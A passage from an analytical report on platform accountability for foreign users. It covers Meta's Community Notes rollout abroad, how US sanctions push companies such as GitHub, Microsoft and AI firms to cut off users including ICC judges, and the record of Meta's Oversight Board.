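Meta feared that this would restrict legitimate speech. The Cato Institute objected similarly and accused the Board of reading the German post in the most hostile way possible, when its author might have been citing crime statistics to argue for stricter immigration rules. By contrast, Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the Board itself seems to be growing more permissive towards harmful and discriminatory speech.

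The British riots gave a practical reason to compare Community Notes with fact-checking. During the riots, fact-checkers labelled posts that gave a false name for the man who attacked children in Southport, and Meta reduced the posts' visibility. X relied on notes, and VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* reports that the think tank Demos found they failed to curb the false claims that fuelled the crisis. Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024) objects that a note does not necessarily mean a post is false, so the two systems do different jobs. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether the comparison was feasible.

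Jahangir (2026) reports in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that Meta has committed to implement, or explore implementing, 80% of the Board's 326 recommendations. By that generous measure, five of the six answers in the table count as commitments.

### Taking Community Notes abroad

Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'* reports that Meta had not consulted the Board before the January announcement. In November 2025, Meta asked the Board only which countries, if any, to leave out when it expanded Community Notes beyond the United States, so the Board's March 2026 opinion neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion.

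Much of the risk abroad comes from how the system chooses notes. The algorithm, which Meta took from X, uses contributors' past ratings to identify those who usually disagree, and publishes a note only if enough of them find it helpful. The ratings don't show what they disagree about. An expert told the Board that contributors in a country split between liberals and conservatives might divide instead over a football star. Agreement between the star's fans and critics could then pass for agreement across the political divide. In a country with several ethnic or religious divisions, a note that is false about a minority could also win approval from both camps of the majority.

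The Board advised Meta not to introduce notes, at least initially, in countries with repressive human rights records and weak civil societies, histories of large disinformation networks, or persistent obstacles to internet access. It also advised against introducing them during a crisis or protracted conflict, or around a major election if Meta's safeguards were inadequate. It said Meta should wait where it could not handle the local languages, and take extreme care where the divisions behind political violence were too complex for the algorithm. The Board gave more weight to harm that notes might cause, such as exposing a contributor to a repressive government, than to the chance that they would fail to stop misinformation.

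The Oversight Board asked Meta to report every six months on its criteria and how it applied them to each country. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2025), updated in June 2026, classes this as "implementing in part" and says the company intends to share progress and "any criteria we consider".

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The Oversight Board's co-chairs responded that they had yet to receive the first report and that the risk factors "certainly exist" in some of these countries (Oversight Board, 2026). OhMyGeek!'s *Las «Notas de la Comunidad» llegan a Latinoamérica en Instagram y Facebook* (2026) relays a more specific complaint from the International Fact-Checking Network, which named Nicaragua, Venezuela, El Salvador and Ecuador. The network said Nicaragua has abolished elections and arbitrarily detained dissidents.

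Meta has not yet gone against the Board's advice on where to launch, because the notes stay hidden during the test, fact-checking continues, and the Board had recommended testing first. But Geekweek's *Nowy plan Mety wywołał oburzenie ekspertów. Użytkownicy ocenią, co jest prawdą* quotes the company's plan to publish notes and gradually phase out fact-checking once it is confident the product works.

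Meta may have chosen Latin America because it experiments where regulators are weakest. In the EU, auditors now check Meta's commitments on disinformation. A simpler explanation is that the system already works in Spanish, but it also works in French and Portuguese, and neither France nor Brazil is on the list.

The American results give these countries some reason to worry. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares the roughly 50,000 notes published in the first year and a half with the 49.3 million pieces of content in the EU that carried fact-checking labels in 2025. The gap exaggerates the difference in human effort, because software copies a fact-checker's label onto matching posts, while each copy of a post needs its own note. But those automatic copies are much of what makes fact-checking useful to Facebook users. The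 number of notes is growing quickly, from 900 in the first six months, but Meta doesn't reduce the reach of a post that receives one.

Foreign users can also miss both the notes and the fact-checks. Mündges explains that notes approved in the United States do not appear to users in other countries, while Meta discourages fact-checkers elsewhere from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country. A false story from an American publisher can therefore carry a correction for users in Ohio but not for users in Nairobi. When Meta announced the Latin American test, it did not say what result would persuade it to keep professional fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries.

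## How US sanctions law cuts foreign users off

Foreign users who dislike Meta's new content rules can keep their accounts, but under US sanctions they can lose their accounts and often their credit cards too. The US government writes the sanctions rules, but private companies carry them out, and many refuse service to more people than the law requires.

### From an emergency to a closed account

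Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. To use it, the President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section, he may then ban people subject to US jurisdiction from dealing in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Act requires him to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and to report to it every six months, but it gives the affected foreigners no role in the decision.

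The US government can embargo a whole country, as it does with Iran, or list particular people and organisations. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the list. OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations* (2026), for example, added the Court's president, Tomoko Akane, and identified her by details such as her date and place of birth.

Once a person is on the list, "US persons", including American companies and their foreign branches, must freeze her property and stop dealing with her. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that the ban covers funds, goods and services, so it can reach even an email account. The ban also covers any entity in which listed persons together own 50% or more, even if OFAC has never named that entity. A careful company therefore has to find out who owns its customers as well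 as check their names against the list.

The regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, set a maximum civil penalty of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A civil penalty does not require wilfulness, but a wilful violation can also bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. If a company earns $10 a year from a user's account, closing it is cheaper than accepting even a one in 30,000 chance of the maximum civil penalty. Most penalties are well below the maximum, but an hour of a lawyer's time would also cost more than the account earns in a year.

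The Act also protects companies from liability for refusing service in good faith in reliance on it. This may not protect a refusal that the law never called for, but few users would go to court over a free account. The result is overcompliance, in which companies avoid the risk of a penalty by refusing more users or services than the law requires.

Companies outside the United States have reasons to overcomply too. US law prohibits causing someone else to violate the sanctions, and National Law Review warns that a company that supports a listed person can be listed itself. A Dutch bank that depends on American banks may therefore drop a customer whom Dutch law allows it to keep.

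### What the law still allows

The President's power does not extend to most published information. In *Kalantari v. Nitv Inc* (OpenJurist), a federal appeals court traces this exemption to the Berman Amendment of 1988, which stopped presidents from using the Act to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. In 1994 Congress extended the exemption to any format or medium. The Act also exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

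An Iranian can therefore lawfully read an American news site. But the Treasury's regulations do not extend the exemption to works that don't yet exist at the time of the transaction, or to much of the software and hosting that people use to create and store things. The exemption thus protects reading a site better than having an account on one. A chatbot writes its answer only after the user asks, so the answer may well fall outside the exemption.

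For Iran, the Treasury filled much of this gap with a general licence, a standing permission that any company can use without applying. OFAC's *General License D-2* took effect on 23 September 2022, a week after Mahsa Amini's death in police custody set off protests across Iran. The Iranian government was restricting the internet, and Thompson Hine's *OFAC issues updated Iran general license covering certain services, software and hardware* (2022) reports that the United States wanted to support the free flow of information to Iranians. The licence covered chat, email, social networks, video calls, online learning, translation and maps, along with tools for evading censorship and the cloud services that support all of these. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) moved these permissions, with some changes, into the permanent rules in May 2024.

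But the licence permits companies to serve Iranians without requiring them to, and using it takes some work. OFAC (2024) allows a company to supply office software but not enterprise management software, such as a payroll program. If a company sells programs as a package, every one must qualify. The company must also take reasonable steps to avoid serving anyone on the sanctions lists, and it may give the Iranian government only services that are free and open to the public.

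Payment is another obstacle. American banks are allowed to process a payment from Iran for a permitted service, but not to debit or credit an Iranian account. An American app store that wants to offer an Iranian programmer's app needs a specific licence, which OFAC grants case by case. A large company could meet these requirements, but it may not bother for a market that brings in little money.

Refusing service can work against the policy's aim. According to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021), Iranians who can't use foreign services must rely largely on domestic ones that the state can monitor. The centre thinks this is especially dangerous for activists, who can go to prison for what they write.

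### GitHub in Iran, Syria and Crimea

GitHub is Microsoft's service where programmers store code and work on it together. In July 2019 it restricted accounts in Iran, Syria, Crimea, Cuba and North Korea. Windows Central's *GitHub developers restricted in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, and other regions* reports that developers there lost paid accounts and private repositories, which are stores of code that only invited people can see. Public repositories stayed open. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, said the company had gone to great lengths "to do no more than what is required by the law".

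If Friedman was right, GitHub's restrictions went no further than the law required, and only the government could fix the problem. GitHub applied to OFAC for a licence and announced in *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) that it could offer Iranians every service, free or paid, public or private. The Next Web's *GitHub is back in action in Iran again after months* (2021) puts the announcement about a year and a half after the restrictions began. Friedman argued to OFAC that access for Iranian developers would serve the American policy of promoting free speech, according to a post quoted in Slashdot's *GitHub Secures License To Operate In Iran* (2021). He added that GitHub was seeking similar licences for Syria and Crimea. The United States ended its general sanctions programme on Syria in June 2025, but the embargo on Crimea has continued long after that.

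The Iranian developers got their private code back because a company with good lawyers wanted them as users. They had no comparable way to make the case themselves, and a smaller service might have decided that they were not worth the cost of applying for a license.

### The judges in The Hague

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. In February 2025 President Trump declared an emergency over its attempts to prosecute Americans and citizens of allies, such as Israel, that have not accepted its jurisdiction. The Treasury put the Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list.

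In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions* recounts that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had not stopped serving the Court. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft stayed in contact with the Court while Khan's account was being disconnected. Smith's statement is compatible with the Associated Press report, because Khan could lose his account while the Court kept its service, but it does not settle who decided to disconnect him.

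By August 2026, the United States had sanctioned nine of the Court's 18 judges, according to NPR's *What life under U.S. sanctions looks like for one ICC judge* (2026). One of them, Kimberly Prost of Canada, told NPR that she began losing American services at random and came home one day to find Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, no longer answered her. Another, Beti Hohler of Slovenia, told the European Parliament that Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had blocked or cancelled her accounts overnight and without warning, according to ERR's *Mitmed ICC kohtunikud jäid USA sanktsioonide hammasrataste vahele*.

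American companies could no longer lawfully serve the judges, with some exceptions. For example, the regulations allow certain transactions in software for personal use, so a few of the services the judges lost may have been legal to provide. Prost's health insurance is a clearer case of overcompliance. She says that AXA, a French company that insures the Court's staff, refuses to pay her claims even though US sanctions do not bind it.

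Sanctions have also affected a judge's family. Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, a Peruvian judge, said that her daughter had lost her Google accounts and her American visa. The daughter lives in another part of the world and has nothing to do with the Court, according to Vedomosti's *Судьи МУС пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов в Amazon и Google из-за санкций* (2026), which relays interviews from *The Guardian*. The sanctions freeze a listed person's property but do not ban services to her relatives, so Google probably did more than it had to, unless the accounts were somehow connected to the judge. However, these reports come from the judges, and the companies may have had reasons they did not make public.

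On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) quotes the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, as promising to cut off the Court's resources, "crippling its ability to operate". But the Treasury issued licences that allow much of the Court's business to continue. The broadest lasts until 7 April 2027, to give member countries time to address American complaints. Another covers email, web hosting and video calls.

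Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, thinks the licence for online services is meant to protect American technology companies by not giving Europeans another argument for replacing them (Cybernews, *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*, 2026). The Court has already switched from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, a German product. If Harrell is right, the possibility of losing European customers restrained Washington more than the judges' complaints did. Iranians cannot make the same threat because they bring American companies very little revenue.

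### Nayara Energy and a European list

Microsoft has also cut off a customer because of sanctions from outside the United States. On 18 July 2025 the European Union listed Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. Microsoft suspended Nayara's services later that month, and staff lost Outlook and Teams. *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* (Outlook Business) reports that Nayara moved to Rediff, an Indian email provider, in the meantime.

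Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. In a statement reported by S&P Global, it accused Microsoft of acting solely on its own interpretation of the EU sanctions. Those sanctions apply to business done in the EU, where Microsoft has a lot to lose, so its caution is understandable. But Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, and the Indian public had no more say in the EU's decision than the Kenyan shopkeeper has in Facebook's rules.

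Nayara sued Microsoft in Delhi for breach of contract. WorldECR (2025) reports Nayara's account that Microsoft restored its services two days after the High Court issued a notice, before any hearing. The court then closed the case and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred, so it never had to decide whether the European sanctions excused Microsoft. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* quotes Microsoft as saying it was still discussing the matter with the EU.

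The lawsuit got Nayara's email back within days, whereas Prost has lived under sanctions for more than a year. Nayara had a contract, money for lawyers and a local court with power over Microsoft's business in a very large market. The lawsuit did not solve the company's larger problems, however. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that the refinery had to cut production because it lacked fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

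### Which countries AI companies leave out

AI companies publish lists of the countries they serve. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, excluded companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran even before it tightened its rules in 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Neither OpenAI nor Google offered its chatbot in any of those four countries that year, and sanctions law only partly explains these exclusions.

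| Whom Anthropic excludes | What US sanctions law requires |
|---|---|
| Users in North Korea | Exclusion, with narrow exceptions |
| Users in Iran | Exclusion, unless the internet rules permit the service |
| Users in Russia | Exclusion of listed persons and limits on some business software |
| Users in China | Exclusion of listed persons and entities they own |
| Majority Chinese-owned firms in other countries | Nothing, unless listed persons own half or more |

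The Iran row is the hardest to interpret. The Treasury's list of permitted services includes translation and online learning but does not mention chatbots. The list is not exhaustive, so a company could argue that a chatbot qualifies, or apply for its own licence as GitHub did. In Russia and China, the companies exclude many people whom sanctions law would let them serve. China's own rules also keep foreign chatbots out, so Anthropic could not bring Claude to users there just by changing its own policy.

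In September 2025 Anthropic extended its exclusions to foreign subsidiaries, after finding that companies from excluded countries were using Claude through them. According to Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), the new rule covers entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, wherever the entities operate. This resembles the Treasury's ownership test, except that it depends on where the owners are based rather than whether they are on a list. A Singapore games studio with a Chinese parent company would lose access even if the parent had never drawn American officials' attention.

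Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives security reasons for the restrictions. It argues that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad would find this pressure hard to resist. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic also feared subsidiaries could use its technology to advance military applications.

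The concern is reasonable, because a company could easily evade a country-based rule by opening an office in Singapore. Anthropic also expected to lose revenue, which makes it less likely that security was a pretext. But majority ownership is a crude measure of danger, since the rule excludes the games studio while a laboratory with a 49% Chinese shareholder passes the ownership test.

Anthropic already excluded companies based in China when it introduced a public rule excluding Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overstates the change by calling it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. The US export-control order of June 2026, which a later section covers, excluded people by nationality rather than companies by ownership.

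An exclusion that a company chooses to impose is easier to reverse than one required by law, because the company can change its terms at any time. But the excluded firm has no equivalent of the Treasury's licensing office to apply to. The games studio could ask Anthropic for an exception, but Anthropic could ignore the request.

### Security and the people who pay for it

Defenders of sanctions say they put pressure on governments without war and stop American companies from helping dangerous regimes. This argument is persuasive when the customer is an Iranian ministry or a weapons manufacturer, but much weaker when the customer is a student in Tehran who wants to make video calls. The Treasury evidently agrees, since it licensed video-calling services to help Iranians get around their own government. A company that refuses her anyway harms her without improving American security, and may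 drive her to a service that Iran's government can watch.

The sanctions on the Court need a different defence, because they target individual judges for their official decisions. Prost says she is on the list because in 2020 she and four colleagues approved an investigation in Afghanistan that dealt in small part with Americans. Rubio bases his defence on consent. The United States never joined the Court, and he argues in The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026) that the country and its people are not subject to its jurisdiction. The Court answers that it may try crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the suspect's nationality.

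The American argument has some force, since people have reason to object when an institution claims power over them without their consent or their country's. But Prost could make the same objection to the US Treasury. The United States can reply that it only tells its own companies whom they may serve, much as the Court claims only to judge crimes committed on its members' soil. Washington also set the issue of consent aside in 2023, when the Biden administration gave the Court evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine, although Russia is not a member either.

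Many individual users get no notice before they are cut off, but some sanctions listings allow time for it. After the Treasury listed Akane and others in August 2026, it issued OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026), which gave companies until 17 September to wind down their dealings with them. A company could use that month to warn a customer and let her save her files, but it could also close her account on the first day.

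A listed person can also appeal, although appeals are slow and address only part of the problem. She can ask the Treasury to remove her name or sue in an American court. The emergency powers Act lets the government show classified evidence to the judge without the other side seeing it, and the provision allowing this does not itself create a right to judicial review. Prost and two colleagues sued in June 2026, and MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that they want to overturn both their listings and the order behind them.

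Winning would remove the legal reason for American companies to refuse to serve the judges, but it would not compel AXA to pay Prost's earlier medical claims or Google to restore the accounts of Ibáñez Carranza's daughter. If the daughter was never on a sanctions list, she cannot ask the Treasury to remove her from it, so she has to persuade Google to restore her access.

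## The Meta Oversight Board

Judge Ibáñez Carranza's daughter can ask Google to restore her accounts, but Google has not set up an independent body to hear her appeal if it refuses. Meta has one, at least for posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The company announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after the violence in Myanmar and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused personal data, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, members write that they had hoped other platforms would take similar steps, but none has.

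### Money, members and cases

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so if it dislikes a ruling, it cannot take back money it has already committed, but it can decline to add more. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* relays a report by Platformer, a technology newsletter, that in spring 2026 Meta was considering whether to stop funding the Board. In May 2026 Meta instead committed another $13 million, which secures the Board's operations through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Meta's previous commitment, in 2024, was larger. It was $30 million according to the Board's annual report, but at least $30 million a year for three years according to CNA.

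Meta also picked the Board's first co-chairs and, together with them, the other early members, under a charter the company wrote. A committee of the Board now selects new candidates, and the trustees formally appoint them. Facebook's users have no vote on any of these appointments. Members serve three-year terms, and the trustees can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they vote. The Board had 21 members at the end of 2025. Three of the five co-chairs at that time were American law professors, and the other two were a former prime minister of Denmark and a former Mexican election official.

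Suppose Meta has rejected the appeal of the student in Jakarta whose picture of an Antifa flag it removed. He has 15 days to appeal to the Board, which will probably not take his case. According to its *Public Comments Portal*, the Board gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. If the Board selects his case, Meta reviews the post again. If Meta then admits a mistake, the Board can issue a short summary decision. Otherwise five members, at least one of them from the region concerned, consider the student's statement, Meta's reasons and comments from the public. A majority of the whole Board must approve their draft. An expedited procedure for urgent cases takes up to 30 days.

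The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that all these decisions bind Meta. The company must restore or remove the post unless doing so would break the law. Under the charter, it should also treat identical posts in the same context alike where feasible.

The Board can only recommend that Meta rewrite the rule it used to remove the student's post. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but can refuse, so the student could win his case and still have his next post removed under the same rule. The same terms apply to policy advisory opinions, such as the one on taking Community Notes abroad, in which the Board advises on a whole policy.

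### Why the Board uses human rights law

The Board checks Meta's decisions against the company's own rules and international human rights law. For human rights law, it relies mainly on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty. Article 19 protects freedom of expression but allows governments to restrict it under three conditions. The rule must be clear enough for people to follow, it must serve a legitimate aim, such as public order or the rights of others, and the restriction must be necessary and proportionate, so a government may not ban something if a milder measure would work.

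The Board's 2024 opinion on the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", shows how the test works. Meta removed posts that used the word about anyone on its list of dangerous people and organisations, because it presumed the posts glorified terrorists. Preventing such praise is a legitimate aim. But Arabic speakers use the word in many ways, and a news report or neutral discussion can contain it without praising anyone. The Board concluded that the blanket ban went too far and that Meta should allow the word unless the post praised a listed person or contained signals of violence.

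Governments signed this treaty to limit their own conduct, and the Board concedes that applying it to a company takes "a degree of interpretation and imagination". The treaty is still a better standard for foreign users than the alternatives. Kenya, Indonesia and the United States have all ratified it, so a user in Nairobi can rely on a rule that her own government has accepted and that neither Meta nor Congress wrote alone. In Abizadeh's terms, this gives her a liberal justification for the rules, one she could accept as a free and equal person, though it gives her no part in making them.

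### One decision for thousands of appeals

In 2023 the Board received 398,597 appeals and issued 53 decisions, about one for every 7,500 appeals. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions for 2024, about one for every 8,600. (The Board reports a 33% rise in appeals, but its two totals imply 40%.) In 31 of the 65 decisions, Meta changed its mind after the Board selected the case and before it ruled. In the other 34, the Board either resolved a disagreement with Meta or confirmed that Meta had been right.

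The appeals come disproportionately from rich countries. In 2024 a third came from the United States and Canada, which had about a tenth of Facebook's daily users a few years earlier. Europe accounted for 25%, Asia-Pacific and Oceania for 14%, and Latin America and the Caribbean for 12%. Central and South Asia, which includes India, accounted for 7%, the Middle East and North Africa for 6%, and sub-Saharan Africa for 3%. Fewer people in Lagos than in Toronto may have heard of the Board or expect anything from it. That seems a likelier explanation than Meta removing fewer posts per person in Lagos.

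The Board can partly correct for this when it selects cases. In 2024 it used its expedited procedure for posts about the violence after Venezuela's election. The decisions it highlights in its five-year review include cases from Iran, Afghanistan, Haiti, Cambodia and Nigeria.

The Board overturned Meta's original decision in around 90% of its 2023 cases, according to Social Media Today. This is not Meta's overall error rate, because the Board looks for difficult cases and every summary decision starts from a mistake Meta has admitted. But it suggests that many of the hundreds of thousands of people whose appeals the Board never considered had a reasonable case.

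Defenders of the Board reply that the number of decisions it issues is a poor measure of its value, because one change to a rule can settle thousands of similar disputes. If so, the Board's value depends mostly on what Meta does with its recommendations.

### What counts as implemented

The Board says in its five-year review that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its more than 300 recommendations. Its annual report, published a few months earlier, gave a similar figure, 74%, but that included recommendations Meta was working on or said it already followed. The Board's August 2025 count was less favorable.

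| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta implemented it | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta implemented part of it | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done it, or already did, but has published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined | 46 |
| Meta left it out of its reply or reframed it | 26 |

The first four rows add up to 77% of the total, close to the Board's headline figure. But only 19% of the recommendations are in the first row, and 34% are in the first two rows, which cover all those with any published proof. Meta may well have carried out some of the others internally, where outsiders cannot check. The share with published proof is also growing, since the first row gained 15 recommendations in a year and the second gained 17.

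Meta's own figure of 80%, mentioned earlier, is looser still, because a recommendation can count towards it before Meta has changed anything. It is a percentage of the recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

In an appendix to that report, Meta gives each recommendation a commitment level, which shows how much of it Meta intends to do (for example, "implementing in part"), and a status, which shows whether work continues. Of the 89 entries for the second half of 2025, Meta marked 21 complete, 49 in progress and 17 long term, and said it would give no further updates on the other two.

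When Meta marks a recommendation "complete", it can mean that Meta has done as much as it intends to do. The Board usually states a test for when it will consider a recommendation implemented, and Meta has closed several without meeting the test. For example, the Board asked Meta to make sure that researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts that Meta shut down in 2024, quickly got access to its replacement. The test was a full list of those researchers, with proof that at least 75% of them had got access within three weeks. Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy, and marked the item complete. The Board also wanted a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said the new tool let them continue their work. Meta closed that item without a survey result, citing user feedback and a public list of improvements.

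The Board also asked Meta to publish regular counts of government requests to remove health misinformation during emergencies, broken down by country and agency. Users abroad could then see how often their own officials were behind a removal. Meta answered that it publishes selected case studies and figures on content it restricts under local law. Those figures leave out the posts the Board was asking about, which Meta removed under its own rules after an official reported them.

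Meta also switched from publishing these updates quarterly to twice a year after 2023. Meta says it agreed on the change with the Board so that its staff could spend more time on the recommendations themselves.

### Measured effects

Some recommendations have changed what people can say. During protests in Iran in 2022, Meta was removing posts with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", aimed at the country's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, because it can mean "death to Khamenei" and Meta treated it as a threat. The Board argued that protesters were using it to mean "down with Khamenei", and Meta agreed to allow it. The number of Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29% across the same set of pages, groups and accounts. New users can't explain the rise, since the set of accounts didn't change, but people may have had more to protest about.

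The evidence on "shaheed" is more detailed but has a similar weakness. After Meta adopted most of the Board's advice, the Board's data team found 19.5% more posts a day that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. The team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, using 31,498 posts. But Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, at the end of September 2024 and Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, in October. Many Arabic speakers would have called both men "shaheed" whatever Meta's rules allowed. The new rule probably helped those posts stay up, but it is hard to say how much of the increase it caused.

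A less political recommendation may have helped more people. Since early 2025, a user who breaks one of Meta's less serious rules for the first time can complete a short lesson to avoid a strike, a mark on the account that can lead to restrictions. Nearly 3 million people started the lesson in three months, and more than 80% finished it. Meta also now tells users when it has removed a post at a government's request and, unless the law forbids it, which government body asked. Knowing that the police reported her post may matter more to a dissident than getting it back.

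All of these changes came from advice that Meta was free to ignore, while the Board has used its binding power to decide a few dozen cases a year.

### The first ruling on a permanent ban

Losing an account usually harms a user more than losing a post, but in its first five years the Board dealt mostly with content. The best-known exception was its 2021 ruling on the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. The Board first ruled on a permanent ban on 4 June 2026, in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after its owner twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that the threats justified the ban.

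The Board was much more critical of how Meta had reached the decision. The journalist got the account closed only because she knew people who worked at Meta. When they first passed on her complaint, the company removed a sexual insult but missed the death threats, which it found only after they raised the matter again. Few journalists in Nairobi or Manila are likely to have such connections, and the Board said that a user without them "would be faced with no recourse".

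Meta had also barred the account's owner ten times from broadcasting live, including seven times for 30 days, but this hardly affected him because his offences were in ordinary posts. Instagram has no temporary suspension between that penalty and a permanent ban. Facebook does, but Meta states on one public page that a user may lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, and on another that it takes ten.

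More than 750 people sent comments that met the Board's terms. Many said that Meta had banned them for sharing child sexual abuse material when they had never posted any, and that they could not appeal or learn why. The Board did not investigate these complaints individually, so some may be false. But it described them as broadly consistent with what its members had been hearing from users since 2020.

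The Board cannot take these people's cases because its charter and bylaws give it no authority over appeals about accounts. It could rule on this ban only because Meta asked it to, and Meta picked a ban that was easy to defend. The ruling was a pilot, so the Board offered general principles instead of formal recommendations, which Meta would have had to answer publicly within 60 days. Meta welcomed the decision, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

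### Two Brazilian elections

On 3 January 2023, two days after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president of Brazil, a Facebook user posted a video of a general urging people to go to the National Congress and the Supreme Court. Text over the video called on them to storm the area. Four people reported it, and within two days seven moderators reviewed the reports and found nothing wrong. On 8 January rioters broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential offices. Engadget's *Oversight Board criticizes Meta for refusing to take down Brazilian pro-insurrection video* reports that Meta removed the video only on 20 January, after the Board had shortlisted the case.

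The Board ruled months later, too late to affect the riot. More usefully, it recommended that Meta develop a way to evaluate its work on elections and publish measures of success. In June 2025 Meta said it had done so, with a framework of eight "pillars". The Board welcomed this in its five-year review but said it had not yet seen the framework in use.

Brazil's next presidential election tested the framework. Before the runoff on 25 October 2026, Lula's campaign accused Meta of suppressing his content on Instagram and WhatsApp to help his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied favouring either candidate and said that technical errors that also affected other countries had disabled some of Lula's advertisements (The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026)).

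Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes'* (2026) reports that the Board issued a statement about the errors on 20 October. The Board said that Meta had applied its anti-fraud rules too broadly to Lula's advertising accounts and should have sent the problem to its internal experts. It also said that Meta still had no public measures of whether its election work succeeded. Meta often cites totals, such as the number of accounts it has removed, but these do not show how many removals were mistakes. The Board was largely repeating a recommendation that it had first made more than three years earlier and that Meta had reported carrying out 16 months earlier.

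Without such measures, people outside Meta cannot easily tell whether it has made an error or done someone a favour. The errors in Brazil may have been innocent, as Meta says. The company made a similar mistake in the United States that same week, when it disabled accounts belonging to No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, and then apologised. The Board said those accounts should have been in cross-check, a programme that gives prominent users an extra review before Meta acts against them. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports that Democratic senator Chris Murphy wanted the matter on a list of investigations for January.

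The American activists thus had a senator's help, while Lula could turn to Brazil's electoral court, which gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it was treating the candidates equally and doubled a daily fine. The Board issued a statement that did not order any action, and it could not have addressed the whole complaint because WhatsApp is outside its scope.

### How much accountability the Board provides

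The Board does well on the standards part of Grant and Keohane's definition. It judges Meta by a treaty the company did not write, and it publishes its reasoning so that users can compare cases. But Meta still writes the rules that moderators apply every day, and it rewrote its policy on hateful conduct in January 2025 without consulting the Board, which could only comment afterwards.

The Board has also obtained information that no user could have obtained alone. Its inquiry into cross-check led Meta to admit that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape penalties, though the public knew of the programme only because a whistleblower had revealed it. In the account case Meta answered every question the Board asked, but the Board has no power to compel answers. After moderators wrongly removed posts on both sides of the American abortion debate, the Board asked Meta to publish the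 data it uses to assess how accurately it enforces its rules on violence, and Meta has not done so.

The Board falls short on sanctions. It can reverse a decision and embarrass Meta, but it cannot fine the company, compensate a shopkeeper for lost sales or replace a manager. This makes it a case of quasi-accountability, an arrangement, usually created by the power-holder, that supplies only some of the three elements. The people the Board protects also did not choose its members.

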